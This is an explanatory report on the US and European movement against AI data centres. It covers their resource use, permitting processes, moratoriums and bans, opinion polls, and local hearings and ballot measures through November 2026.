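# How Popular Movements Shape Restrictions on AI Data Centres

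## What is a data centre, and who decides whether one is built?

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software. Email, online banking and video depend on data centres, and the newest and largest ones exist to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2025 a broad public movement, strongest in the United States, has demanded that governments ban, pause or limit the construction of data centres. Many governments have agreed. By August 2026 the news site Heatmap had counted more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centres, according to the Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* Governments have to act on these demands through a system of permissions that nobody designed with AI in mind, and that system explains a good deal about which restrictions exist.

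### What a data centre takes and gives back

Racks of servers take up most of the floor. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a brief for a policy research institute in New York State, describes the rest: general-purpose processors, the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic for AI, fibre-optic cable, batteries and generators in case the power fails, and a cooling plant to stop the servers overheating. Computing equipment uses roughly half or more of a site's electricity and cooling can use another 38% to 40%, according to *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), a report for members of Congress by the Congressional Research Service. Demand for electricity is steady day and night, all year. US data centres used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and a Department of Energy study projected 6.7% to 12% by 2028.

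Data centres use water mainly for cooling, and much of it evaporates. Scott gives 300,000 gallons a day for an average company-owned site, about as much as 1,000 households use, and an estimated 5 million gallons a day for a very large one. The amount also depends on the cooling method. *Colossus 2* (2026), a profile of one of the world's largest AI sites by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists air-cooled equipment, which evaporates little or no water but generally needs more electricity for the same cooling.

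Land needs vary too. The Rockefeller Institute of Government reports that one developer wants to build a 300-megawatt data centre on 120 acres at Lysander, near Syracuse. The Congressional Research Service describes a Pennsylvania proposal, Project Bolt, that could put 18 buildings on 700 acres.

In return, a host community gets tax revenue, sometimes a lot of it. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, projects $1.3 billion, according to *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States* (Saxena, 2026). States subsidise the same projects to attract them. Scott cites a state study that put Virginia's sales-tax exemption at nearly $1 billion, and Texas reportedly spent $1 billion on data centre subsidies in its 2025 fiscal year. Because the county collects property tax while the state forgoes sales tax, a project can be a good deal for the county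 but a poor one for the state.

Most of the jobs are temporary. A typical project employs about 1,500 construction workers, and the studies Scott reviews found between 12 and 30 construction jobs for every permanent one. Texas waives its sales tax on equipment for projects that create as few as 20 qualifying jobs, if they also invest $200 million. A Northern Virginia trade group reported a lower ratio of construction to permanent jobs, about two to one, when it credited data centres with about 36,700 construction jobs and 17,900 operating jobs across the state in 2023. Much of the difference is probably because Virginia has accumulated operating staff at hundreds of sites over many years, whereas a town with one project gets the construction jobs only once.

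### How big they are

Data centres are usually measured by the power they can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. The table runs from a small server room to the largest campus now under construction. The first four rows use Scott's figures. The Virginia row uses a figure from the market tracker Cleanview, as cited in Getlen's *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (2026), and the last two rows use Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The right-hand column uses Scott's rate to show how many average US homes would use as much electricity as each site, assuming the site runs at full power all year.

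| Site | Power | Homes with the same consumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Micro data centre | 0.1–0.15 MW | 80–120 |
| Ordinary company-owned data centre | 5–10 MW | 4,000–8,000 |
| Average US data centre, 2025 | 40 MW | about 32,000 |
| "Hyperscale" data centre (at least 5,000 servers) | 100 MW | about 81,000 |
| Largest operating site in Virginia | 243 MW | about 197,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW | about 768,000 |
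| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin, planned for 2028 | 2,263 MW | about 1.8 million |

Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 MW from August to early November 2026, and on 6 November ranked the site second to a 1,037 MW campus at New Carlisle that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's data centre database lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, which puts it first. Both figures exceed the average draw of the city of San Diego, about 800 MW. These are outside estimates, based mostly on satellite images and permits, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

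They also cover only "IT power", the capacity the computers need. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%, while actual consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity. A law that sets its threshold in megawatts therefore has to specify whether the threshold applies to IT power, total capacity including overheads, or actual consumption.

The number of data centres is uncertain because there is no standard definition. In Virginia, Scott counts 570, the Congressional Research Service counts more than 660, and Cleanview, which tracks large sites with a known power capacity, counts 371.

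### Training sites and inference sites

AI companies use data centres to build models from data, which is called training, and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference.

To train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), a company runs a single calculation on tens of thousands of chips or more. The chips exchange results constantly, so it helps to put them close together, on a site with a great deal of electricity. No user is waiting for a reply, so the site can be far from any city. Few companies train such models, and the few sites that suit the work are enormous. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

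Inference is easier to spread over many sites of more ordinary size, because a single request occupies a small number of chips for a short time. Companies also have some reason to put these sites near their users, because distance adds delay. How much the delay matters depends on the product, since a fraction of a second is noticeable in a spoken conversation but irrelevant when a model takes ten minutes to write a report.

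In practice the two overlap. Epoch AI notes that companies may experiment, train and serve users at the same site. A large campus can also split its chips among several jobs or customers. For example, SpaceXAI, which owns Colossus 2, shares it with Anthropic and the coding-software firm Cursor. A county board reviewing an application cannot be sure which kind of work the site would do, and the owner can change the mix after it opens.

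### The permissions a US project needs

A data centre needs approval from more than one agency. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) describes the process in that state, which is broadly similar elsewhere. The steps below are in the usual order, though several often happen at the same time.

The first step is local zoning, in which a city or county divides its land into zones and lists what owners may build in each. If the list already allows a data centre, the use is permitted "by right", so officials check the plans against existing standards and have little room to refuse. In Utah, they generally do this without a public hearing. If the land needs rezoning or the project needs a special-use permit, the decision is discretionary, and a council or board commonly votes on it after a public hearing. That vote is the local government's clearest chance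 to stop a project, and the one on which residents have the most influence.

The difference can be worth a lot of money. In Chatham County, North Carolina, a company that planned a 750 MW data centre is suing over the county's temporary halt. The company says it spent more than $11 million after a county permit confirmed that the use was allowed by right, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. A state can also take the decision away from local government. Utah's Military Installation Development Authority, a state body, controls land use in its project areas in place of the city or county.

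The project then needs electricity. Smaller data centres connect to a utility's local wires, while those of several hundred megawatts usually connect to the high-voltage transmission system. The utility or transmission operator studies whether the grid can carry the new load and what upgrades it needs. The Congressional Research Service notes that no standard federal process governs these studies. A weak grid can delay a project for years even if nobody votes against it. State utility commissions regulate retail electricity rates and review some large supply contracts. Utah has special rules for projects that expect to reach 100 MW within five years, but the rules don't require public notice or comment on the individual contract.

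States can use this step to stop construction throughout their territory. Texas halted new data centre connections pending an audit involving ERCOT, the operator of most of the state's grid, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). A developer can avoid part of the process by using its own power plant, but then it has more to do at the next step.

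Environmental permits for data centres mostly come from state agencies, even where the underlying law is federal. Backup diesel generators are usually the reason a site needs one. Utah requires an air-quality approval once a site's equipment would emit 5 tons a year of a common regulated pollutant, and the public gets at least 30 days to comment on the draft. Lawyers warn in Stanford Law School's *Getting to Yes* that air permits have a separate timetable from local approval and often take longer. Many projects avoid the heavier reviews. Virginia listed 184 air permits for its 660-odd data centres in November 2025, and a Utah project that buys water from an existing supplier usually needs no separate state approval for the water.

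A state can refuse a permit to one project, or stop issuing permits to a whole class of projects. On 14 July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for up to a year for new data centres of 50 MW or more. Pennsylvania has made local consent a condition of state permits. Developers can also choose between states. SpaceXAI put the gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests it may have done so to get faster approval.

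The federal government has much less say over whether a given data centre is built. No federal law governs where data centres go. Federal agencies can block parts of a project: the Army Corps of Engineers can refuse a permit to fill wetlands, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves interstate gas pipelines. A data centre on private land with an ordinary grid connection may need none of these approvals.

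FERC also oversees the transmission system, and it is trying to speed up connections. In June 2026 it ordered the regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for "large loads", meaning new customers of 50 MW or more at a single site (National Law Review, 2026, *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection*). But its authority is limited. PJM, which runs the grid in a large eastern region that includes Virginia, had proposed to cut power to large customers that lacked matching new generation. In October FERC rejected most of the plan, partly because it intruded on the states' jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed studying new power plants and new large customers together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

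Congress could claim more of this power, but so far it has moved cautiously. In September 2026 the House voted 417–3 for a bill on who pays for the new infrastructure that data centres need. The bill would require state regulators to consider making data centres pay, but the regulators could decide against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Greg Landsman Wants Federal Rules on Data Center Power Costs* (2026).

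Federal land is the main exception, because the federal government controls its use. TechRadar's *'Public lands belong in public hands'* reports that developers are already planning data centres on Army property in Texas and Utah. A November 2026 bill would require Congress to authorise any data centre on land that the Interior Department or the Forest Service manages. The bill's supporters see federal sites as a way round state and local opposition.

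### The forms a restriction takes

The narrowest restriction is refusing a single project. A council votes against a rezoning, and the rules for other projects don't change. The developer may sue. In Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan's Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026), Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania argues that small towns then have to choose between an unwanted project and a lawsuit they can't afford.

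A moratorium is a temporary legal halt to approvals or construction, usually to give officials time to study the subject and write permanent rules. State law often limits a local moratorium to one year and requires a valid public purpose, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*. Lysander chose six months, and Montgomery County, Maryland, chose 18. Montgomery's moratorium applies to any project without a building permit, S&P Global reports, including those whose developers may have spent years on a site. Elsewhere, a project may have a vested right, which is legal protection from rules adopted after the project was approved or work on it began.

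A permanent ban has no end date. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved one. A size cap prohibits only data centres above a threshold, set in megawatts or floor area. Campaigners in Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment against any data centre that needs 25 MW or more, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* The amendment would allow an ordinary company's servers but prohibit every hyperscale site. Officials can also replace a moratorium with a size cap. Groton, Connecticut, began with a one-year moratorium on data centres larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those above 12,500, according to *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, an advocacy group that favours such measures.

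A government can approve a project on certain conditions. Local governments may require a minimum distance from homes, limits on noise, or payments to the community. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits in return for one proposed data centre, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Pennsylvania sets conditions statewide, including that developers pay for their own energy infrastructure. Strict enough conditions can have the same effect as a ban, because a developer that finds them too expensive will leave.

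In Europe, national governments hold more of the planning power. In England a minister can overturn a council's refusal on appeal, and in 2022 the Dutch government used a national rule to keep new hyperscale sites out of most of the country. Ireland acted through the electricity grid instead. From 2021, its regulator and grid operator in effect closed the Dublin area to new data centre connections for several years.

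## Who opposes data centres, and are their complaints accurate?

Most campaigns against data centres begin with residents who have just heard about a proposal near them. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, more than 300 people came to a council meeting in a room built for 80. The council voted unanimously to remove data centres from the plan for the site, less than two weeks after the project became public. The building would have covered only 27,000 square feet, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). In Menomonie, Wisconsin, the proposal was for 320 acres. Blaine Halverson, who founded the local group Uniting West Wisconsin, wants local governments to write tougher ordinances before developers arrive. The outcry led to new zoning plans, WXPR's *In a big way, data centers are underwater with the public* (2026) reports.

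Environmental organisations often got involved only after local communities had started organising. A campaigner at the Dogwood Alliance, which works to protect Southern forests, said the pace of proposals had caught many organisations "flat-footed" and left communities to do the first organising themselves (Engelfried, 2026, *The data center backlash that's uniting America*). Food & Water Watch, a national group, later backed the moratorium bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2026, and hundreds of other groups have joined its call for a national halt. In Seattle, by contrast, the climate group 350 Seattle and the local Democratic Socialists of America held public forums on data centres in autumn 2025, before anyone had announced a large project in the city. Their campaign was already under way when plans for at least five became public the following April, and Seattle soon adopted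 a moratorium.

The conflict over data centres is moving into farming areas. About 87% of existing US data centres are in urban areas, but two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas, according to Pew Research Center figures in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Residents of Saline, Michigan, rallied in December 2025 against a $7 billion project on local farmland. In Coweta County, Georgia, opposition grew sharply after the utility moved to take about 300 properties by compulsory purchase for a transmission line to a data centre. Willie Nelson, the country singer who helped found the charity Farm Aid, has told his followers that no town needs a data centre. He earlier protested against fracking and the Keystone XL pipeline, according to Axios' *Data center backlash echoes fossil fuel politics* (2026).

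Populists on the left and the right oppose data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a federal moratorium bill. In Hernando County, Florida, a conservative grassroots group called Humans First organised a protest against data centres, and the county commission unanimously approved a yearlong moratorium, according to The Verge's *The left and right agree on one thing*. Construction unions often support data centres. WAMC's *As Westfield data center permit vote looms* reports that about a hundred trades workers faced two dozen protesters at a September hearing in Westfield, Massachusetts.

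Europe has a more centralised campaign. More than 100 organisations in 15 countries, including Greenpeace UK and several Friends of the Earth branches, support Stop Dirty Data Centres, which demands an immediate moratorium on new large sites while governments write stronger rules. The campaign planned protests in eight countries for 6 and 7 November 2026, according to TechRadar's *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition* (2026). It lists more harms than American campaigns usually do, including surveillance, damage to mental health and electronic waste.

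### How fast the movement grew, and who pays for it

Data Center Watch, a tracker run by an AI research firm, counted 833 active US opposition groups across 49 states at the end of March 2026, up from 396 groups at the end of 2025. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) adds that campaigners collected nearly as many petition signatures in the first three months of 2026 as in the previous six. Because the tracker counts groups rather than members, its count is a better measure of how widely the movement has spread than of how many people belong to it.

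Some critics say the movement is less spontaneous than it looks. Commentators on the energy industry have accused national environmental funders of paying for apparently local groups, and a developer in Utah has claimed that organisers bused opponents in. Jefferson Public Radio reports both accusations without figures for the money or the buses. National organisations openly take part, and Data Center Watch tracks formal groups that coordinate their messages across state lines. But a national funder can pay for a campaign over an existing grievance, as in Coweta County, where the utility's demand for land started the anger. Paid organising also doesn't easily explain the size of the majorities that pollsters now find.

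### What the polls found

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a survey from 2–18 March 2026. Gallup asked people whether they favoured or opposed building AI data centres in their local area, with the same wording it uses for nuclear power plants. Of all respondents, 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, and that figure has never passed 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

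Opposition then grew. *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the share of respondents opposed to new data centres "in their area" rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. In mid-August, a poll of 2,045 registered voters for Heatmap found 75% opposed to a data centre near their community, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). Common Dreams reports that 61% of voters in that poll were strongly opposed, compared with 42% who were opposed, strongly or otherwise, a year earlier.

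Measured opposition differs between polls partly because they offer different answer choices. Annenberg let people choose neither support nor opposition, and 25% did. The distance specified in the question also matters. In an October CNBC poll about a site within 10 miles of home, 63% were opposed and 13% in favour, according to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*.

Several of these surveys have results by party. The Verge Today (2026) gives Gallup's. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) covers Quinnipiac University's September poll, and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) covers an academic survey of 1,000 adults in August. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) covers a New York Times/Siena poll of likely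 voters in early September. Its questions were about data centres anywhere in the US, and its party figures are based on respondents' 2024 vote.

| Poll, 2026 | Place asked about | All opposed | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Figures from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, March | Local area | 71% | 75% | 74% | 63% | The Verge Today |
| Annenberg, June–July | Local area | 61% | 69% | 53% | 54% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
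| Academic survey, August | Own community | 65% | 76% | 67% | 52% | Talking Points Memo |
| Quinnipiac, September | Own community | Nearly 75% | 85% | 76% | 55% | WSHU |
| New York Times/Siena, September | The whole US | 61% | 75% | 60% | 47% | TechRadar |

Most Republicans are opposed in all four local polls, so the movement is bipartisan, though it may be becoming less so. The gap between Democrats and Republicans is 12 points in the March poll and 30 in Quinnipiac's, but different pollsters ran them, and some of the difference could come from their methods.

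Opposition is no longer limited to data centres in people's own communities. Earlier in the year, the *GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026), from the advocacy group Climate Power, found that voters favoured building data centres in the US by 43% to 34% but opposed them in their own communities. By autumn, more people opposed than supported them nationally too. The cleanest comparison comes from a September poll of likely Maryland voters, which asked half the sample about data centres anywhere in the state and the other half about one near their community. WMAR's *Maryland voters see higher electric bills, other downsides from data centers* reports that 78% of the first group and 77% of the second were opposed. Fortune's *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (2026) reports that only 8% of opponents live near a data centre, and Pew found that living near an existing or planned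 site has little effect on people's views. Most opponents are therefore judging data centres by what they expect or have heard.

Opposition to data centres is widespread, but respondents to the Times/Siena poll gave more weight to the economy and foreign policy. They preferred limits (56%) to a total ban (38%). Voters still approved 40 of the 41 restrictive measures on ballots in November.

### What people say on Reddit

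In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) collected more than a decade of Reddit discussions about data centres, up to January 2026. Unlike poll respondents, Reddit users aren't limited to a pollster's questions. After filtering out irrelevant and ignored posts, the researchers had 798 posts with 102,328 comments.

Two engineers agreed on rules for labelling a post as for, against or neutral, and each labelled the same sample of 300. They then had four AI models label that sample, and used the best one, DeepSeek v3.1, to label all the posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with the engineers averaged 0.66, compared with 0.79 between the two engineers.

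The model labelled 31% of posts as against data centres, 12% as in favour and 57% as neither. Posts against data centres drew about 8.5 times as many comments in total as posts in favour. Upvotes made up about the same share of votes on both sides, so Reddit users weren't downvoting supportive posts more heavily.

The researchers then sorted the opposing posts by argument. Of these, 43% were about water and electricity as scarce resources, 34% were about secrecy and disputed approvals, 13% were political calls for a pause, and 8% were about who profits and who pays. The posts that drew the biggest reaction were political, especially those with news of Sanders's call for a pause, whereas the comments beneath opposing posts focused on power plants and cooling. Anyone who judged the movement by its most popular posts would overestimate how much of it is about national politics.

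The method makes some of these results more likely. One of the labelling rules counts any post that expresses concern about water, electricity, cost or health as opposition, even if its writer would accept a data centre on the right terms. The sorting by theme also used the model's explanations of its labels instead of the original posts, so resources may be prominent partly because of the rule. Only 12 of the 96 favourable labels were clear enough to sort by theme. Koyama and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users don't represent affected communities.

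### Checking the complaints

Data centres can raise household electricity bills, but the size of the effect depends on the state. A large data centre can need new lines, substations and power plants. If the utility recovers those costs from all its customers, households pay for equipment that serves one company. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, identified 130 transmission projects approved in 2024 in seven states of the PJM grid region solely to connect data centres, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). But a big new customer also pays towards the existing grid, which can lower everyone else's share where the grid has spare capacity.

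The effect on customers' bills therefore depends on spare capacity and on how regulators divide the costs. In North Carolina, other parties challenged that division in a rate case brought by the utility Duke Energy, and a proposed settlement would require a separate tariff for very large customers. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to seek rates that cover the full cost of serving its sites, but the promise is voluntary. One respondent to the August academic survey said that local water and electricity prices had more than doubled since a data centre arrived. The data centre may not have caused the increase, because fuel costs and unrelated grid repairs also affect bills.

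The complaint about water is accurate for some sites but badly wrong for others. Amazon reports that its data centres worldwide withdraw an average of 0.12 litres for each kilowatt-hour their computers use. At that rate, a 100 MW site running at full capacity would use as much electricity as 81,000 homes but take only about 76,000 gallons of water a day, roughly as much as 250 households. That would make it a minor customer for most water systems. Scott's figure for a very large site is 5 million gallons a day, equal to about 17,000 households, which could overwhelm a small system.

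Amazon's number is a company average, so it doesn't show how much water any particular site uses, and it leaves out the water that power plants use. Koyama and colleagues note that nobody reports water use reliably for individual sites, which makes it hard for a town to find out whether its data centre will use a lot of water. Water use depends mostly on the cooling method. Saving water generally takes more electricity, so a campaign that gets a site to use less water may also increase its demand for power.

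News coverage has made the confusion worse. Andy Masley, a writer who has spent a year and a half challenging claims about AI's environmental effects, examines a widely read headline that blamed dry taps on a data centre's water use. The article was about damage during construction, when the site wasn't yet using water for cooling. Residents with dry taps have a legitimate complaint either way, but careless construction calls for a different remedy than a limit on cooling water.

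Air pollution depends mainly on whether a site makes its own electricity. Backup diesel generators run during tests and power cuts. At the Westfield hearing, a resident objected to 13 generators that he said would burn 130,000 gallons of diesel in six months. Gas turbines that supply a site's everyday power can run all year and pollute much more. A Reddit post in the Koyama study describes plans for 15 turbines, totalling 225 MW, to power the first phase of an 800 MW campus in Independence, Missouri. A data centre that draws on the grid emits little exhaust itself in normal operation, although the power plants that supply it may pollute elsewhere.

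Noise is an even more local problem. Cooling fans run day and night, and their loudness at a neighbour's bedroom window depends on the equipment, the distance and any barriers in between, so neither a national average nor a developer's general assurance is useful to that neighbour. A town can settle the matter only by setting a noise limit at the property line and measuring the sound there.

Opponents are right that data centres create few permanent jobs for their size and cost. But the Westfield developer expects as many as 2,000 construction jobs over 8 to 10 years, which is why the carpenters came to the hearing. In Maryland, 37% of likely voters said data centres would have a negative effect on jobs, and 26% said a positive one. Building a data centre doesn't destroy many jobs, so some of those voters may have been thinking of AI's effect on employment.

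Critics of tax breaks for data centres have a strong case at state level, where exemptions like those in Virginia and Texas are costly, but a weaker one locally. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, found that 14 states do not properly disclose how much revenue they lose to these tax breaks, according to The Answer San Diego's *Poll*. Forgone tax is a true loss only when the company would have built there anyway, and without disclosure it is hard to judge how often that happens. In Maryland, 48% of likely voters expect data centres to reduce state and local tax revenue, but in a host county like Loudoun, in neighbouring Virginia, they can increase local revenue.

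Secrecy may be the best-founded of the general complaints, because much of the information needed to settle the others is missing. Rules on disclosing incentive deals and consulting residents vary from place to place, and companies report water use in ways that prevent comparison between sites. In Wisconsin and elsewhere, residents have accused local officials of hiding their talks with developers. The charge doesn't fit every project. Westfield's has been public since at least 2021, and its developer rejects accusations that his company communicated poorly with the city.

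### Are people objecting to the buildings or to AI?

If people mainly object to AI itself, quieter fans and fairer electricity rates won't change many minds. Axios' *The coming data center comms offensive* (2026) describes data centres as a stand-in for larger anxieties about AI, jobs and inequality, and Vox's Future Perfect also interprets the backlash as a proxy for dread of AI. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, argues that physical effects can't be the main reason, because support for a local data centre is now lower than for a coal plant, even though coal plants shorten the lives of people nearby. It adds that arguments about costs and benefits shift support by only a few points, even among people who believe them.

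The best evidence that opposition to data centres stems from opinions of AI is an experiment. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* surveyed 1,991 adults in July and compared their reactions to data centres, warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. People weighed the pros and cons of the other three, but judged data centres by their opinion of the AI industry. Slides by the polling firm Public First (2026) also show much more opposition among people who think AI is bad for society. Neither result fully establishes the cause, because researchers can randomly assign the type of building a person is asked about but not that person's opinion of AI.

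Masley argues that the backlash is mostly about data centres themselves. His main evidence is how people answered open-ended poll questions. In Gallup's poll, half of opponents mentioned resource use, about a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs. Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI. In the August academic survey, 28% cited the environment and 13% cited distrust of AI or its industry. In the Times/Siena poll, 32% named water or the environment as their biggest concern, 18% named distrust or dislike of AI, and another 10% named AI regulation. Masley also doubts that the backlash is a disguised attack on big technology companies, because polls find that more people like than dislike each of the largest data centre companies.

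Quinnipiac's poll in March offered opponents three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water and 41% noise, according to Quorum Report's *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers* (2026). AI wasn't on the list, so the result isn't evidence that opponents don't care about it.

The changes over time support Masley. Opposition to local data centres rose 12 points in Annenberg's surveys, while the share of Americans who expected AI to harm the country stayed at 39%. Frequent users of AI were much more hopeful about it than people who never used it, but just as opposed to a data centre nearby. If dread of AI were causing opposition to grow, that dread should have grown too, and frequent users should have been less opposed. The other side can reply that people already dreaded AI and data centres gave them something to oppose.

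People's stated reasons may also not fully explain their opposition. Someone who dislikes AI may be quicker to believe a frightening claim about water, and then sincerely give water as their reason. A fight over a local site can also turn someone against AI. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that protesters use "AI" to refer to many different technologies and grievances. They give the example of vandals who left a slogan about burning data centres on the walls of Mila, a research institute in Montréal.

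The polls show that fear of AI explains some of the opposition to data centres but not all of it. Between one in eight and one in five opponents volunteer it as a reason, and many volunteer something else. Masley notes that very few of the answers about AI resemble the worries of safety advocates, even though a third of Americans told an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October that AI carries a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A better test would describe the same building to some people as a store for hospital records and to others as a site for AI, and vary its water use and its effect on bills. Masley would be wrong if most of the opposition disappeared when the description left out AI.

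## How does public pressure become a rule?

A majority in a poll has no legal force, so residents who want a restriction have to get it from a local council, a legislature, a governor or a direct vote. If they are refused, they can try to replace the people in office. Since early 2026, campaigners have tried all of these routes, often turning to another when the first failed.

### The crowded hearing

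Residents of New Brunswick, New Jersey, got a planned data centre dropped nine days after they learned of it. The investment firm Amzak Capital Management wanted to build it on the site of a former car factory, next to housing. Residents learned of the plan at a technical committee meeting before the council's final vote in mid-February 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Una ciudad de Nueva Jersey renuncia a un 'data center'*. A video about the project spread online, and campaigners handed out leaflets, mostly on Rutgers University's local campus. On the night of the vote, before taking any questions from the public, officials told the crowd that they were dropping the data centre.

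The council had therefore decided before anyone spoke, so the residents' arguments that evening can't have persuaded it. The size of the crowd, or the week of organising behind it, probably persuaded the council instead.

The council also conceded little, because the data centre was one small part of a redevelopment with 600 apartments and warehouses for small businesses. Common Dreams' *'A Big F*ck You to Big Tech'* reports that the council replaced it with a park and kept the rest of the scheme. Mayor James Cahill showed no hostility to the industry, telling the news agency AFP that data centres were becoming an important part of modern economies and that towns everywhere were debating how to fit them in.

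Other New Jersey towns have since taken the same legal step of deleting data centres from the uses a plan allows. More than 100 towns in the state now have some kind of ban, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ towns are still fighting data centers*. Bridgewater adopted a plan in 2025 that allowed a data centre at a vacant office site. In September its council banned data centres from the rest of the township, and it later removed them from the plan for that site too. A developer who wants to build one there must now get a variance, an exception to the zoning rules, from the zoning board.

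Removing data centres from a town's list of permitted uses works best before a developer has spent much money. Residents' objections have not stopped the cloud company CoreWeave in Kenilworth, where it already has a large project under way and has paid for about $150 million of electrical equipment. A developer has sued the town of Andover. Activists now want Governor Sherrill to impose a three-year statewide moratorium so that towns don't have to fight alone.

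Public protest doesn't always succeed, either. In March 2026 the city council of Independence, Missouri, gave the AI infrastructure company Nebius more than $6 billion in tax breaks despite months of protest, according to KBIA's *After these Independence councilmembers supported an AI data center, voters ousted them* (2026). New Brunswick gave up one small building, whereas Independence would have given up an 800 MW campus, which may explain much of why one council yielded and the other didn't.

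### The ballot

Opponents in Independence next tried to force a public vote on the tax breaks. The city replied that its charter didn't allow one, and on 25 March a judge agreed. The law did allow a vote in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a town of about 12,000 people. Its referendum on 7 April appears to have been the first municipal vote of this kind in the country, according to Katzenberger (2026), in *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum*.

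The Port Washington measure requires voters' approval before the city creates a tax incremental district for a project that costs more than $10 million. Such a district uses the growth in an area's property tax to pay for development there. The measure, which doesn't ban anything, passed by 2,710 votes to 1,371, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The vote came 17 days before Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, although MultiState, which tracks legislation, describes ballot measures as the alternative that communities turned to after that veto. The veto may well have encouraged other communities.

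By 11 August voters had decided only four ballot measures on data centres, all in favour of tighter limits (Ballotpedia News, 2026). On 3 November they decided 41 more in ten states, and 40 of those votes went against data centres. Ohio had 21 of the November measures and Illinois had seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

The 40 results have very different effects. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, banned data centres that use more than 25 MW. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centres. One Kansas measure bans, for ten years, any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters gave themselves a veto over any development costing more than $450 million on one former industrial site. In Nevada, voters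 refused to open a tract of land to data centres. Several Illinois questions and one in New Jersey were only advisory, so officials can ignore the results.

The New Republic's headline *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) is wrong. The votes were local, and the industry won in North Dakota, one of the ten states. The article itself reports construction bans in at least six places.

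Other totals exist, mostly because people counted different things at different times. The New Republic had confirmed only 33 results against data centres when its article appeared. Redbud Consulting found at least 45 measures, some still provisional on 4 November, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. That fits the 44 approvals and one defeat in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Redbud may have used a wider definition, since it isn't obvious what qualifies. Talking Points Memo, for example, includes a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counts the whole year up to 13 November and finds that voters favoured limits in 46 of 47 cases. The figure of thirteen states in Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, may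 also include votes from earlier in the year.

Whichever total one uses, it makes the public look more united than it is. If about two-thirds of people in most towns oppose data centres, as the polls suggest, nearly every town will vote against them. Port Washington's measure won 66% of the vote. Several in Ohio won more than 70%, and the local group Conserve Ohio won all ten charter amendments it supported. But in many of these places, a quarter or more of the voters voted no.

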